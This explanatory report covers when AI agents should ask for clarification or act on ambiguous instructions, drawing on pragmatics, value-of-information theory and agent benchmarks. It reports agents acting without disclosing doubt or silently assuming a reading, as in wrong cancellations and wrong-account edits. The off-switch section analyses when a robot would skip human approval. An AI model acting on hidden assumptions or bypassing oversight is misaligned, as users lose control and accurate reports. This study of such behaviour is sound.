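# When AI agents should ask and when they should act on unclear instructions

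## Unclear instructions and what an agent can do about them

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by editing files, sending messages, booking flights or operating a computer. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which often leaves unclear what they want done. The agent can then ask, look for the answer itself, or act on its best guess. Asking interrupts the user and delays the work. Guessing wrong can be worse because, while a chatbot that misreads a request produces a useless paragraph, an agent may delete a folder before anyone notices the mistake.

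A user tells an agent to "email the third-quarter report to Sam". The user's address book lists Sam Lee, a colleague, and Sam Ortiz, an outside client. The agent has the report and an email account, but it can't tell from the instruction alone which Sam the user means, and it may not be able to recall the email once it is sent.

### Ambiguity, missing details and two look-alikes

An instruction is ambiguous when its words fit two or more readings that call for different actions. "Sam" could mean Lee or Ortiz. Verbs can be ambiguous too. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, includes office tasks in which "finalize" could mean saving a document or sending it, and "clear" could mean archiving notifications or deleting them. *ClarEval* (2026) describes a request to "clean up" a dataset, which coding agents tend to read as an order to drop the rows with missing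 values, so a user who wanted those values filled in loses data. If two folders hold identical copies of the report, "the report" has two readings, but the instruction isn't ambiguous in this sense because no one needs to choose between them.

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out a detail the agent needs to act as the user wants. The Sam instruction doesn't specify whether to send the report as a PDF or a spreadsheet, or what to write in the covering note. A programmer's instruction to set up a new project is also underspecified if it doesn't name a database.

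Ambiguity and underspecification aren't sharply separate, since one could also say that the user left out Sam's surname. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks with details removed, calls a request ambiguous if it has several valid interpretations that each lead to a complete answer, and underspecified if it can't be solved without the missing information. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses "underspecification" for both and defines it as an omission that leaves "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors" possible. For an agent, the distinction mostly affects how to phrase the question. It can usually ask about an ambiguity by offering a short list of options ("Lee or Ortiz?"), but it may have no options to offer when a detail is missing.

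An instruction that rests on a false premise can look like an unclear one, but it needs different handling. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the third-quarter report, which the finance team has not finished. The request is clear, but the agent needs to tell the user that the report does not exist. The worst response is to send the second-quarter report instead. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes computer tasks of this type. In one, a user asks the agent to delete the folder "Q3 Drafts" and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Among 27 models that reliably went ahead when the user's claim was true, the average model still went ahead in 28% of runs when a count on the record contradicted the claim. When the user made no claim about the contents, the figure was 67%. Stating the premise evidently gave the models something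 to check.

In the second situation, the user has not yet decided. They may still be wondering whether the client should see the figures at all, in which case they can't yet answer "Which Sam?" *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of shopping and similar tasks, separates preferences the user holds but has not mentioned, such as a shoe size, from those the user discovers along the way. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates wants them as soon as the agent describes a shoe that has one. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) models the user's intent as a hidden state that can change at every turn, so a reading that was right at the start may be wrong later. The same thing happens in coding when someone asks for a dashboard and realizes only after seeing the charts that they wanted a table.

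### Why every instruction leaves something out

Work on human conversation suggests that competent speakers normally leave things out, so incomplete instructions are not necessarily a fault that users should correct.

The philosopher H. P. Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it, which he called implicature. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) points out that someone who hears "He is in the grip of a vice" must settle who "he" is, when the remark applies, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a clamp before they know what the speaker has said. The missing surname in the Sam instruction is also a gap in what is said, not in what is implied.

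The second half rests on Grice's cooperative principle, the expectation that each party contributes what the shared purpose requires. One of its maxims asks speakers to be as informative as necessary, and another, which Grice thought disputable, asks them to be no more informative than that. In his example, a driver standing by a car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. She has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but her remark would be irrelevant unless she thought this at least possible. Since she seems to be cooperating and knows the driver can work this out, he can infer that she means him to believe it. Grice extended the expectation from talk to practical help. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects an assistant to hand over four, not two or six.

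An agent can apply this reasoning to the Sam instruction. A user who types only a first name presumably thinks it is enough, which favours the Sam they write to every day. But in Grice's account the hearer also relies on both people having the relevant facts and knowing that they share them, and here the user may have forgotten that the client is called Sam too. Grice accepted that a remark can have several possible explanations, sometimes an open-ended list, and that what it implies is then indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature still lists lack of determinacy among the problems for theories of this kind, along with clashes between the maxims and a tendency to predict implications that nobody meant. Grice's theory explains well why people leave things out, but it doesn't provide a procedure that always recovers what they omitted.

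The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe conversation as a continuous effort to add to common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share. The parties stop when they both believe they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which can fall short of perfect understanding. They also try to keep their combined effort low, an idea that goes back to *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). A speaker will often give a rough description and let the listener fix it, because this is quicker than composing a flawless one. In one recorded exchange, a speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park". The listener asks a clarifying question that takes about a second, checking that the speaker means Joe Wright, and the speaker says yes.

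Short phrases work because of shared history. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had pairs of people refer repeatedly to the same figures. One pair needed 54 words and six turns to settle on a figure the first time, but only four words and two turns by the sixth round. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions is like someone who hears the four-word version without having heard the previous five rounds.

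Clark and Brennan argue that when messages do not arrive as the sender produces them, as with letters and email, it takes the other party a lot of effort to repair a misunderstanding, so people write more carefully to begin with. Instructing an agent that works alone for an hour while its user is in a meeting is much more like sending an email than talking face to face, but users often write as if the agent could check with them right away.

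### How well models fill the gaps by default

Yang and colleagues measured what happens when a prompt omits requirements and nobody adds them. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a job. They then checked how often outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 met the stated and the unstated requirements.

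In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, though, leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6%. Models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, which apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, accuracy drops of over 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

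Writing every requirement into the prompt did not solve the problem either. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but when the prompt contained 19 requirements, accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

These models are well out of date, and the exact percentages should not be applied to current ones. The study also used synthetic prompts and concerned developers writing standing instructions for an application. Yang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for ordinary users, who can try again until they get one good response. That is less reassuring when the response is an email that has already been sent. The pattern seems more durable than the numbers. A model's defaults cover what most people want most of the time, but they don't include facts specific to one user, such as which Sam that user means.

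### The agent's options

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts their responses to an unclear query into three types: asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, or showing no sign of noticing that the query was unclear. Agents that act on the world have somewhat more options, which differ mainly in what the user can correct and when.

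| Option | With the Sam instruction | What the user can correct, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Sam Lee or Sam Ortiz?" | The reading, before anything happens |
| Look it up | Check who received the last quarterly report | Nothing, unless the agent reports what it found |
| Silent assumption | Send to Lee and report "Done" | The damage, if the user happens to notice |
| Stated assumption | "I'm taking Sam to be Sam Lee" | The reading, but in time only if the message comes before the sending or the act is reversible |
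| Several versions | Two drafts, one for each Sam | The choice between them, before sending |
| Clear part only | Attach the report, write the note, leave the address blank | The open detail, before sending |

When people frame the problem as a choice between asking and guessing, they forget that the agent can also look up the answer. If the sent-mail folder shows that every earlier quarterly report went to Lee, asking who should get the new one wastes the user's time. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) prompts its question-writing model to ask about what the user intends and never about data that the tools can retrieve.

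However, an agent that looks up a record may not discover that a request is ambiguous if the search hides other matches. Zhao and colleagues gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name, and varied what the search showed. Across 36 models, agents cancelled in 20% of runs when the search listed both reservations, and in 54% when it showed one but gave the count as two. When it returned the first match with no sign of another, they cancelled in 79% of runs, about as often as when only one reservation existed. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and two GPT-6 models from OpenAI, never cancelled when the search counted or listed a second record. When the search hid it, they cancelled in at least 93% of runs.

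Making the model more cautious can't fix that last case without also making it act less often when there is only one Sam. If an address-book tool returns only the first Sam, and nothing else the agent can read reveals a second, even a careful agent will act before asking as often with two Sams as with one. Zhao and colleagues showed the harm in a simulated shop by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A lookup that refused to return any account until the user's street address matched removed those errors, and agents completed about as many tasks as when there was only one customer, provided the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

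Agents that silently assume one reading of an unclear instruction are hard to study because the assumption often works. *AgentAbstain* describes five cases of ambiguous or contradictory wording in which no model pointed out the problem. When a model chose the less harmful reading, the paper calls the result "safety-by-luck". The user gets no warning that the agent may send the document the next time it is told to "finalize" it.

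Stating the assumption is better, but researchers disagree about how much credit it deserves. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* puts it in its own category. *ClarEval* counts "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure, because the agent invented a constraint to avoid asking. Both seem right for their settings, and the choice between them depends on when the agent states the assumption. Zhao and colleagues hold that an agent may act if it has seen that each claim behind the act is true, has asked the user to settle it, and received an answer, or discloses it while the act can still be undone. "I've sent it to Sam Lee" fails that test, and "I'll send it to Sam Lee in ten minutes unless you object" passes it. Making an act reversible doesn't ensure that the agent discloses its doubt. When the researchers did this for 13 of the older models, those that had held back acted more often, and 11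 of the 12 that acted despite a count of two told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. Their standard is strict, since it requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely the second record is. The rival approach weighs the value of an answer against the burden of asking.

Offering several versions helps when the user is undecided, because they can react to a draft more easily than to an abstract question. But the user has to read every version, and the approach only works for things the agent can prepare without committing to them. For example, emailing both Sams would disclose information to Ortiz.

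Doing only the clear part of a task saves time when the unclear detail doesn't affect that part, but often it does. For example, a covering note to a client is worded differently from one to a colleague, so an agent that writes the note before asking for the address may have already assumed who the recipient is without saying so.

### Asking what is meant and asking for permission

An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants, and requests permission when it has already identified an action and needs to know whether it may take it. The two are easy to confuse because both interrupt the user and both may end in a click. *Handle approvals and user input*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build agents on its Claude models, describes software that distinguishes them. In Anthropic's examples, an application must handle requests for approval, such as permission to delete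 files, and requests for clarification, such as which database to use for a new project.

An agent can understand an instruction and still lack the authority to carry it out. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a booking agent whose user has set a limit of $100, when the current fare is $120. The agent knows the passenger, the date and the flight, so it has nothing to clarify, but it needs the user to raise the limit. The proposed system shows the user the $20 excess and asks only for that increase. In another case, using a $500 nonrefundable certificate for a $348 fare would forfeit $152. The system requires separate approval of that loss, even though it follows from a booking the user wanted.

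An agent can also have all the authority it needs and still not know what to do. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) examines the consent box that appears when an agent is about to email a financial report. A user who chooses "Always Allow" authorises every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment. With that setting on, the agent may write to either Sam, but it still does not know which one the user meant.

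*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) explains why checks on permission cannot stand in for checks on meaning. Anyone can later confirm whether a purchase went over budget, but whether it was what the user wanted can only be estimated from indirect signs such as complaints and corrections. Answering one question also doesn't settle the other. If the user replies "Ortiz", the agent knows where the report should go, but company policy may forbid sending unpublished figures to clients. Wang and colleagues treat such a prohibition as one the user's approval cannot lift.

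The law that governs human agents, such as brokers and estate managers, connects the two questions more closely than most software does. Zhao and colleagues cite the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. By that rule, an assistant that sees two Sams in the address book and has no other way to tell which one is meant would ordinarily not yet have authority to write to either.

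## The value of an answer and the decision to ask

An answer is useful to an agent only if it might change what the agent does. If the agent would email the report to Sam Lee whatever the user said, asking "Which Sam?" wastes the user's time. Decision theorists quantified this idea as the value of information decades before anyone applied it to language models.

To calculate it, an agent needs a list of things the user might mean, a probability for each, and an estimate of what the user loses if the agent acts on the wrong one. The expected loss of an action is its loss under each reading multiplied by the probability of that reading, summed over the readings. The value of an answer is the expected loss of the best action now minus the expected loss of the best action after the answer. The agent doesn't know in advance which answer it will get, so it averages the later loss over the possible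 answers:

V(q) = minₐ Σ p(θ) L(a, θ) − Σ p(y) · minₐ Σ p(θ | y) L(a, θ)

Here θ is what the user means, L(a, θ) is the loss from action a if the user means θ, and y is an answer to question q. The term before the minus sign is the expected loss if the agent acts now, and the term after it is the expected loss if the agent asks first, not counting the loss from asking itself. Asking therefore gives a lower total expected loss exactly when V(q) exceeds the loss from asking.

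*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea of value of information to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). The idea reached dialogue systems long before today's agents. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, an older paper posted online in 2013, describes a system called the Receptionist and proposes using the value of information to pick its questions. The main practical difficulty, which the paper also points out, is that an exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of questions and answers. Most later systems look only one question ahead.

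### The Sam instruction in minutes

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the user means Lee. If the report goes to the wrong Sam, the user loses 30 minutes, whichever Sam it is. Answering a question takes 2 minutes. If the agent guesses Lee, the expected loss is 20% of 30 minutes, or 6 minutes. If it asks and the user answers correctly, the user loses 2 minutes. The answer is worth 6 minutes, so asking saves the user 4 minutes on average.

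With these times, the agent should ask whenever its best guess has more than a 2 in 30 (about 7%) chance of being wrong. If a wrong email wasted only 8 minutes, the threshold would be 2 in 8 (25%), and an agent that was 80% sure should send the report without asking.

Users sometimes give the wrong answer, perhaps because they click the first name without reading the second. If the answer is right only 90% of the time, an agent that follows it will send the report to the wrong Sam 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 3 minutes. The answer is then worth 3 minutes instead of 6, and the net gain from asking is 1 minute. If the answer were right only 80% of the time, it would be worth nothing. Hearing "Ortiz" would only make the two Sams equally likely, so the agent would do just as well by always sending the report to Lee.

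When asking carries no penalty, an answer never makes a well-informed agent worse off on average, since the agent can ignore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this. Plotted against the agent's probabilities, the expected reward of each action is a straight line. The expected reward of the best available action is the highest of these lines at each point, which forms a curve that bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of that curve over the possible answers is at least as high as its value at the agent's current belief. The proof assumes that the agent has the same actions available before and after the question, and that its possible later beliefs average out to its current one. In the example with 90% reliable answers, the agent hears "Lee" 74% of the time and becomes 97% sure of Lee, and it hears "Ortiz" 26% of the time and drops to 31%. The weighted average is 80%, where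 it started.

Language models draft a few possible actions and pick one, rather than comparing every option, so they may fail to make good use of an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give an upper bound on the resulting loss. Suppose rewards span a range D, the agent writes K drafts, and each draft has at least a 1 − δ chance of coming within ε of the best possible action. The expected shortfall is then at most ε + (D − ε)δᴷ. With a range of 30 minutes, an ε of 1 minute, a δ of 20% and three drafts, the bound is about 1.2 minutes. An answer has to be worth more than this bound plus the burden of asking before the agent can be sure that asking is worthwhile.

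### When one mistake is much worse than the other

Sending the report to Lee, a colleague, by mistake is a nuisance, but sending it to Ortiz, an outside client, discloses figures the company has not published. Suppose the first mistake wastes 5 minutes and the second is as bad as wasting 500.

| Chance the user means Ortiz | Send to Lee | Send to Ortiz | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 400 | 2 | Send to Lee |
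| 50% | 2.5 | 250 | 2 | Ask |
| 90% | 4.5 | 50 | 2 | Ask |
| 99.8% | 4.99 | 1 | 2 | Send to Ortiz |

*Expected loss in minutes, assuming the user answers correctly.*

If there is a 90% chance that the user means Ortiz, the agent should still ask. If it couldn't ask, it should send the report to Lee, even though Lee is probably the wrong person. If the chance of Ortiz is 20%, as in the earlier case with an 80% chance of Lee, the agent shouldn't ask, because a wrong guess would waste only 5 minutes.

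The agent should ask whenever the chance that Ortiz is the intended recipient is between 40% and 99.6%. A single confidence threshold, such as "act if you are 90% sure", can't reproduce this rule, because the agent needs to be only 60% sure to write to Lee but 99.6% sure to write to Ortiz.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that do this calculation respond to the stakes. In their version of Twenty Questions, identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point and diagnosing one of 15 diseases earned 10. When the penalty for each question was the same in both tasks, their agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a confidence threshold had stopped. They also tried nine settings for the rival methods and found that the best one depended on the penalty. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of these was a confidence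 threshold of 90% when the penalty was 0.01 or 0.02 points, and 50% when it was 0.10. A developer who uses a threshold would therefore have to find a new one for each task and penalty.

### When a guess can bring the answer

Suppose that, instead of asking or acting immediately, the agent states its assumption and gives the user ten minutes to object before it emails Lee. Reading the notice takes the user half a minute, and correcting it takes another 2 minutes. A correction is needed 20% of the time, so the user spends an average of 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 minutes, less than the 2 minutes a question takes.

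This depends on the user reading the notice. If they miss one notice in four, a wrong email goes out 5% of the time, which adds 1.5 minutes on average. The total rises to 2.3 minutes, so the agent should ask after all.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this possibility into their agent. They gave it ambiguous factual questions and had another language model play a user who intended one of the possible meanings. In one version the agent's answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could correct it. With a small Llama model, their agent needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct it than when its answer was final. Every other method they tried needed more, because none of them could take into account that a correction might be less of a burden than a question.

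### Choosing which question to ask

The same calculation can rank questions. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied it to StackExchange, a network of websites where volunteers often need more details before they can help. In their example, someone wants help configuring environment variables on a computer that runs Ubuntu. Asking which version of Ubuntu they have makes sense. Asking about the make of their wifi card is unlikely to help. Asking whether they have one exact version on one exact type of machine is too narrow, since the helper would learn very little from a "no".

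Rao and Daumé's system finds the ten posts most similar to a new one and collects the questions people asked about them, along with the replies. One neural network estimates how likely each reply is, and another estimates how much more complete the reply would make the new post. The system scores a question by multiplying the two estimates for each reply and adding up the results. Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 sets of a post, a question and an answer, and trained the networks on about 80% of them. They report that the system beat simpler models when experts judged the questions.

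The experts rarely agreed on the best question. Rao and Daumé hired ten of them, who worked in pairs on 500 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs scored 0.15 on which question was best. They scored 0.87 when agreement only required one expert's best question to be among those the other found acceptable. Several questions are usually good enough, so avoiding useless ones probably matters more than finding the best. The system can't determine whether to ask at all, because its score leaves out the burden of asking and how well the helper could do without an answer.

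In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) instead chose questions by how much uncertainty the answers would remove. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when only one remains. In each of 150 simulated shopping tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 played a customer who wanted one of ten similar products and answered only yes or no. Another copy of GPT-4 proposed eight questions and predicted the customer's answer for each product. The system then asked the question that would leave the least entropy on average. After three questions, it picked the right product more often than two ordinary ways of prompting GPT-4 did after four.

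An answer can remove uncertainty without improving the outcome. Suppose the user in the Sam example has four identical copies of the report and is equally likely to mean any of them. Asking "Which copy?" would remove 2 bits of uncertainty, while asking "Which Sam?" would remove only 0.72 bits if there is an 80% chance that the user means Lee. An agent that maximises information gain will therefore ask about the copies first, even though the answer has no value because Sam receives the same report whichever copy the agent sends.

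Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information in which the agent's only goal is to be certain. They then compared the two standards in otherwise identical agents. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the agent that used the value of information gave answers of similar quality to the agent that sought certainty and to another that asked until its entropy was low enough, but those two asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With the small Llama model, the agent that sought certainty asked up to nine questions per conversation and never scored above 0.54 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the agent that used the value of information reached 0.55 with between five and six questions.

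The difference in quality was small, and the method was not the best on every measure. A reasoning agent that drew 20 samples and took a vote scored 0.56 with about as many questions, but it used more computing. When users could make corrections, the agent that sought certainty scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation instead of 3.6. The method's main benefit was that users answered fewer questions.

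The results were stronger in a set of simulated cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. For users it had no examples of, the agent that used the value of information satisfied 56% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions in this setting, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked by about six percentage points. Asking carried almost no penalty here, so that agent presumably did worse because it chose worse questions or made worse use of the answers.

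When an agent can ask several questions, choosing them by information gain can work better than considering only the next question's value, because the question that removes the most uncertainty can make the next one more useful. With the ten equally likely products, "Is it the third one?" and a question that splits the products five and five both raise the chance of a correct guess from 10% to 20%, so they have the same value if the agent must choose straight afterwards. But four even splits can identify the product, while asking about four products one by one raises the chance only to 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* combines the two standards by having the agent ask only when a question is expected to both reduce uncertainty about the goal and improve the agent's use of its tools.

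### Questions about tool calls

An agent acts by filling in something like a form. To send an email, it has to specify the recipient, the attachment and so on. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses these forms to work out what the agent doesn't know.

Their system, SAGE-Agent, starts by having a language model write several candidate tool calls and mark as unknown any field the instruction doesn't settle. A field with a known value gets a certainty of 1. An unknown field with n possible values gets 1/n, and one that could contain anything gets a certainty close to 0. The certainty of a candidate is the product of the certainties of its fields. Other information can narrow the options. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to call "Alex from work", and the contacts include two people called Alex, but only one has a work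 number, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

Suppose the Sam email has two possible recipients and two possible file formats, making four candidate calls, each with a probability of 1/4. If the agent asks about the recipient, the answer leaves two candidates and raises the chance of picking the right call from 1/4 to 1/2, so the question is worth 1/4. In general, the system calculates a question's value by grouping the candidates by the answer each implies, adding up the highest probability in each group, and subtracting the highest probability overall.

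It then subtracts a penalty of 0.5 for each earlier question about the same field. If the best remaining score is less than a tenth of the leading candidate's probability, the agent stops asking and makes the call.

Suri and colleagues tested this on 716 simulated tasks in document editing, vehicle control, stock trading, travel and file management, with a language model playing the user. On unclear requests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, their system got 59.7% of the tool calls completely right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best rival, an agent whose prompt described the forms, got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. A standard agent that could ask questions got 42.9% right with 2.68. The paper reports these as gains of 7 to 39%, but those are relative improvements, and the lead over the best rival was four percentage points. As in the experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the larger effect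 was on the number of questions.

The system leaves out some of what made the Sam decision difficult. It assigns equal probability to every possible value of an unknown field, so it would give the two Sams equal chances even if the user writes to Lee every day. It also treats all wrong calls as equally bad, so a question about the file format scores the same as one about the recipient, although the wrong format is a trivial mistake and the wrong recipient could leak the company's figures. The penalty applies only to repeated questions, so the first question about each field carries none. This may be why the system still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed. The underlying theory allows for all of these factors, and a developer could add past behaviour, weight mistakes by their severity and penalise every question.

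Suri and colleagues also used the same probabilities to train small Qwen models, giving more reward for tool calls when the probabilities were high and for questions when they were low. On a test of whether models know when to ask, call a tool or decline, this raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% for the same training without the probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 36.7% to 62.9%, compared with 45.1% without the probabilities. These figures are the best of three runs.

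### Deferring to someone who can say no

The value of information also helps explain when an agent should let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that has an action in mind but isn't sure the human wants it. The robot can switch itself off, take the action without giving the human a chance to intervene, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. In this report's terms, proposing the action and waiting amounts to a permission request.

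Let U be the action's value to the human, with switching the robot off worth 0. Acting at once is worth the average of U. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. This is the earlier result about free answers, with the human's decision as the answer.

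Suppose the robot is about to send the report to Ortiz and is 90% sure that the user wants this. Sending it gains the user 5 minutes if the robot is right and loses 500 if it is wrong. Acting at once therefore gains 4.5 − 50 = −45.5 minutes on average. Waiting gains 4.5, because the user allows the email when it is right and blocks it when it is wrong. If the robot were certain that the user wanted the email, waiting and acting would be worth the same, and it would have no reason to prefer supervision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build agents that are uncertain about how good their actions are.

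The result is weaker when the user makes mistakes. Suppose the user makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whatever the robot proposes. Waiting is then worth 4.05 − 5 = −0.95 minutes, so the robot does better to switch itself off. This may be acceptable to the user, since the email doesn't go out. It is more worrying when the robot is more reliable than the user. If a good action gains 30 minutes and a bad one loses 30, and the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, acting at once is worth 27 minutes. Waiting for a user who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 25.5 minutes. A robot that only maximises expected value would therefore act without waiting for the user.

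Real people's error rates vary. They are presumably less likely to approve a disaster than to misjudge something minor, which makes deferring more attractive when the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the original paper models human error with a soft-max function and the robot's beliefs with a normal distribution, and argues that neither is usually realistic. It works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

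Taking the user's attention into account has a similar effect. If a question takes 2 minutes of the user's attention, the robot should wait only if waiting improves the expected outcome by more than 2 minutes. In the Ortiz example the improvement is 4.5 minutes, so the robot should still wait. At 99.99% confidence the improvement is 0.05 minutes, so it should act. Whether that is safe depends on whether the 99.99% estimate is accurate, and an overconfident agent will skip the question in cases where it needed to ask. A developer who doesn't trust the agent's estimates can require approval for certain actions regardless of the calculation's result.

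Even a rational human can block a good action if the agent has seen something they haven't, such as an email from Ortiz asking for the report. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where the human and the agent have different information. An agent can reduce this problem if its request includes what it found.

### What the rule takes for granted

This method relies on the agent's probabilities, which may be wrong. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave reasonably accurate probabilities when guessing animals but less accurate ones for diseases. Their agent matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions. The two exceptions were in the Twenty Questions game with Gemini, when the penalty for asking was highest. At 0.20 points per question, an agent that never asked scored 0, and theirs scored −0.96. An agent with accurate estimates would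 not do worse on average than one that never asks, because it would ask only when the answer was worth more than the penalty. Unless this result was due to chance, their agent overestimated the value of the answers.

One possible cause is how the model predicted its future beliefs. Dong and colleagues gave it an imaginary answer and asked it to estimate the probabilities again, so nothing forced the new estimates to average out to its current ones. Suppose a model that is 80% sure of Lee becomes 97% sure after any reply, even to a question about the weather. It would calculate that the expected loss falls from 6 minutes to 0.9, making that question look worth 5.1 minutes. Developers could check for this by testing whether a model assigns any value to questions unrelated to the task.

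The agent may also leave the user's intended meaning out of the possibilities it considers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose five possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation. If none of the five is right, the agent can't calculate what it would gain by learning the right one. Similarly, if a search of the address book returns only Sam Lee, the agent will calculate that asking "Which Sam?" has no value, even if the user meant a different Sam.

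The probabilities often don't need to be very accurate. With equal losses of 30 minutes, the agent should ask whether the chance of a mistake is 10%, 20% or 30%, because all of these are above the 7% threshold. Errors close to the threshold also waste little time. If the true chance is 5% and the agent asks anyway, it loses half a minute on average. Confidence thresholds rely on the same probabilities and also ignore the stakes. A later section covers how an agent can get better probabilities.

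A second objection is that nobody knows the losses. In the experiments, the researchers set them. Dong and colleagues decided that a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as an animal, and in one of their experiments Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set no penalty for messages within a word limit. A real user has never said that leaking the report would be as bad as losing 500 minutes, and may not think of a breach of confidence in minutes.

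But the decision often stays the same over a wide range of losses. At a 90% probability that the user means Ortiz, asking is the better choice when a wrong email to him would be as bad as losing 50, 500 or 5,000 minutes. Acting becomes better only when the loss falls below 20 minutes, so the user only has to judge whether the leak would be worse than that. Any agent that sometimes asks and sometimes acts is already treating some mistakes as worse than others, and people can correct its estimates more easily if they are written down. Accurate estimates matter more when a mistake is very unlikely but very harmful, because a tenfold error in either the probability or the loss can then change the decision.

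The rule also assumes that the user can give a useful answer. If the answer is unreliable, the agent may do better not to ask. Suppose, as before, that the agent is 90% sure the report should go to Ortiz, and that the user's answer is right 90% of the time. If the user says "Ortiz", the agent becomes almost 99% sure. Sending the report to Ortiz would still lose about 6 minutes on average, compared with 5 for sending it to Lee, so the agent should send it to Lee whatever the user says. The question is therefore worth nothing, although it would be worth 4.5 minutes if the answer were certain to be right. Asking would justify 2 minutes of the user's time only if the answer were right more than 95% of the time.

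Few people would want an agent to ask which Sam they meant and then ignore the answer. The calculation shows that a quick question with two buttons is too unreliable when the mistake would be this serious. The agent could ask a question that is harder to answer wrongly, such as "This will send unpublished figures to Sam Ortiz, who is outside the company. Is that right?" This question takes longer to read, but it is more valuable because the answer is more reliable.

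Language models played the users in the experiments by Piriyakulkij, Suri, Nguyen-Hien and their colleagues, so how reliable real users are is mostly unknown. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against human judges, who agreed with it in 72 of 89 cases on whether to accept the agent's answer. They also report that their method held up with an inattentive simulated user. But researchers specify what a simulated user wants, while a real user may still be undecided. An agent should expect less from asking an undecided user a question and may do better to show a draft.

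## When during a task to ask

In the Sam example, the agent decides once whether to ask or send the report, but in a longer task it could ask at many points. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. Asking at the start would have avoided that work, but the agent might also have been about to open a file that contained the answer.

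### Waiting for the answer to turn up

Suppose the agent guesses that the user means calendar quarters, with a 30% chance of being wrong. Answering a question takes the user 2 minutes. The agent can first take two preliminary steps that have a 50% chance of showing which quarters the user means, and ask only if they don't.

| What the agent does | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Ask at once | 2 |
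| Read two files, then ask if still unsure | 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 |
| Draw two charts from the guess, then ask if still unsure | 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8 |

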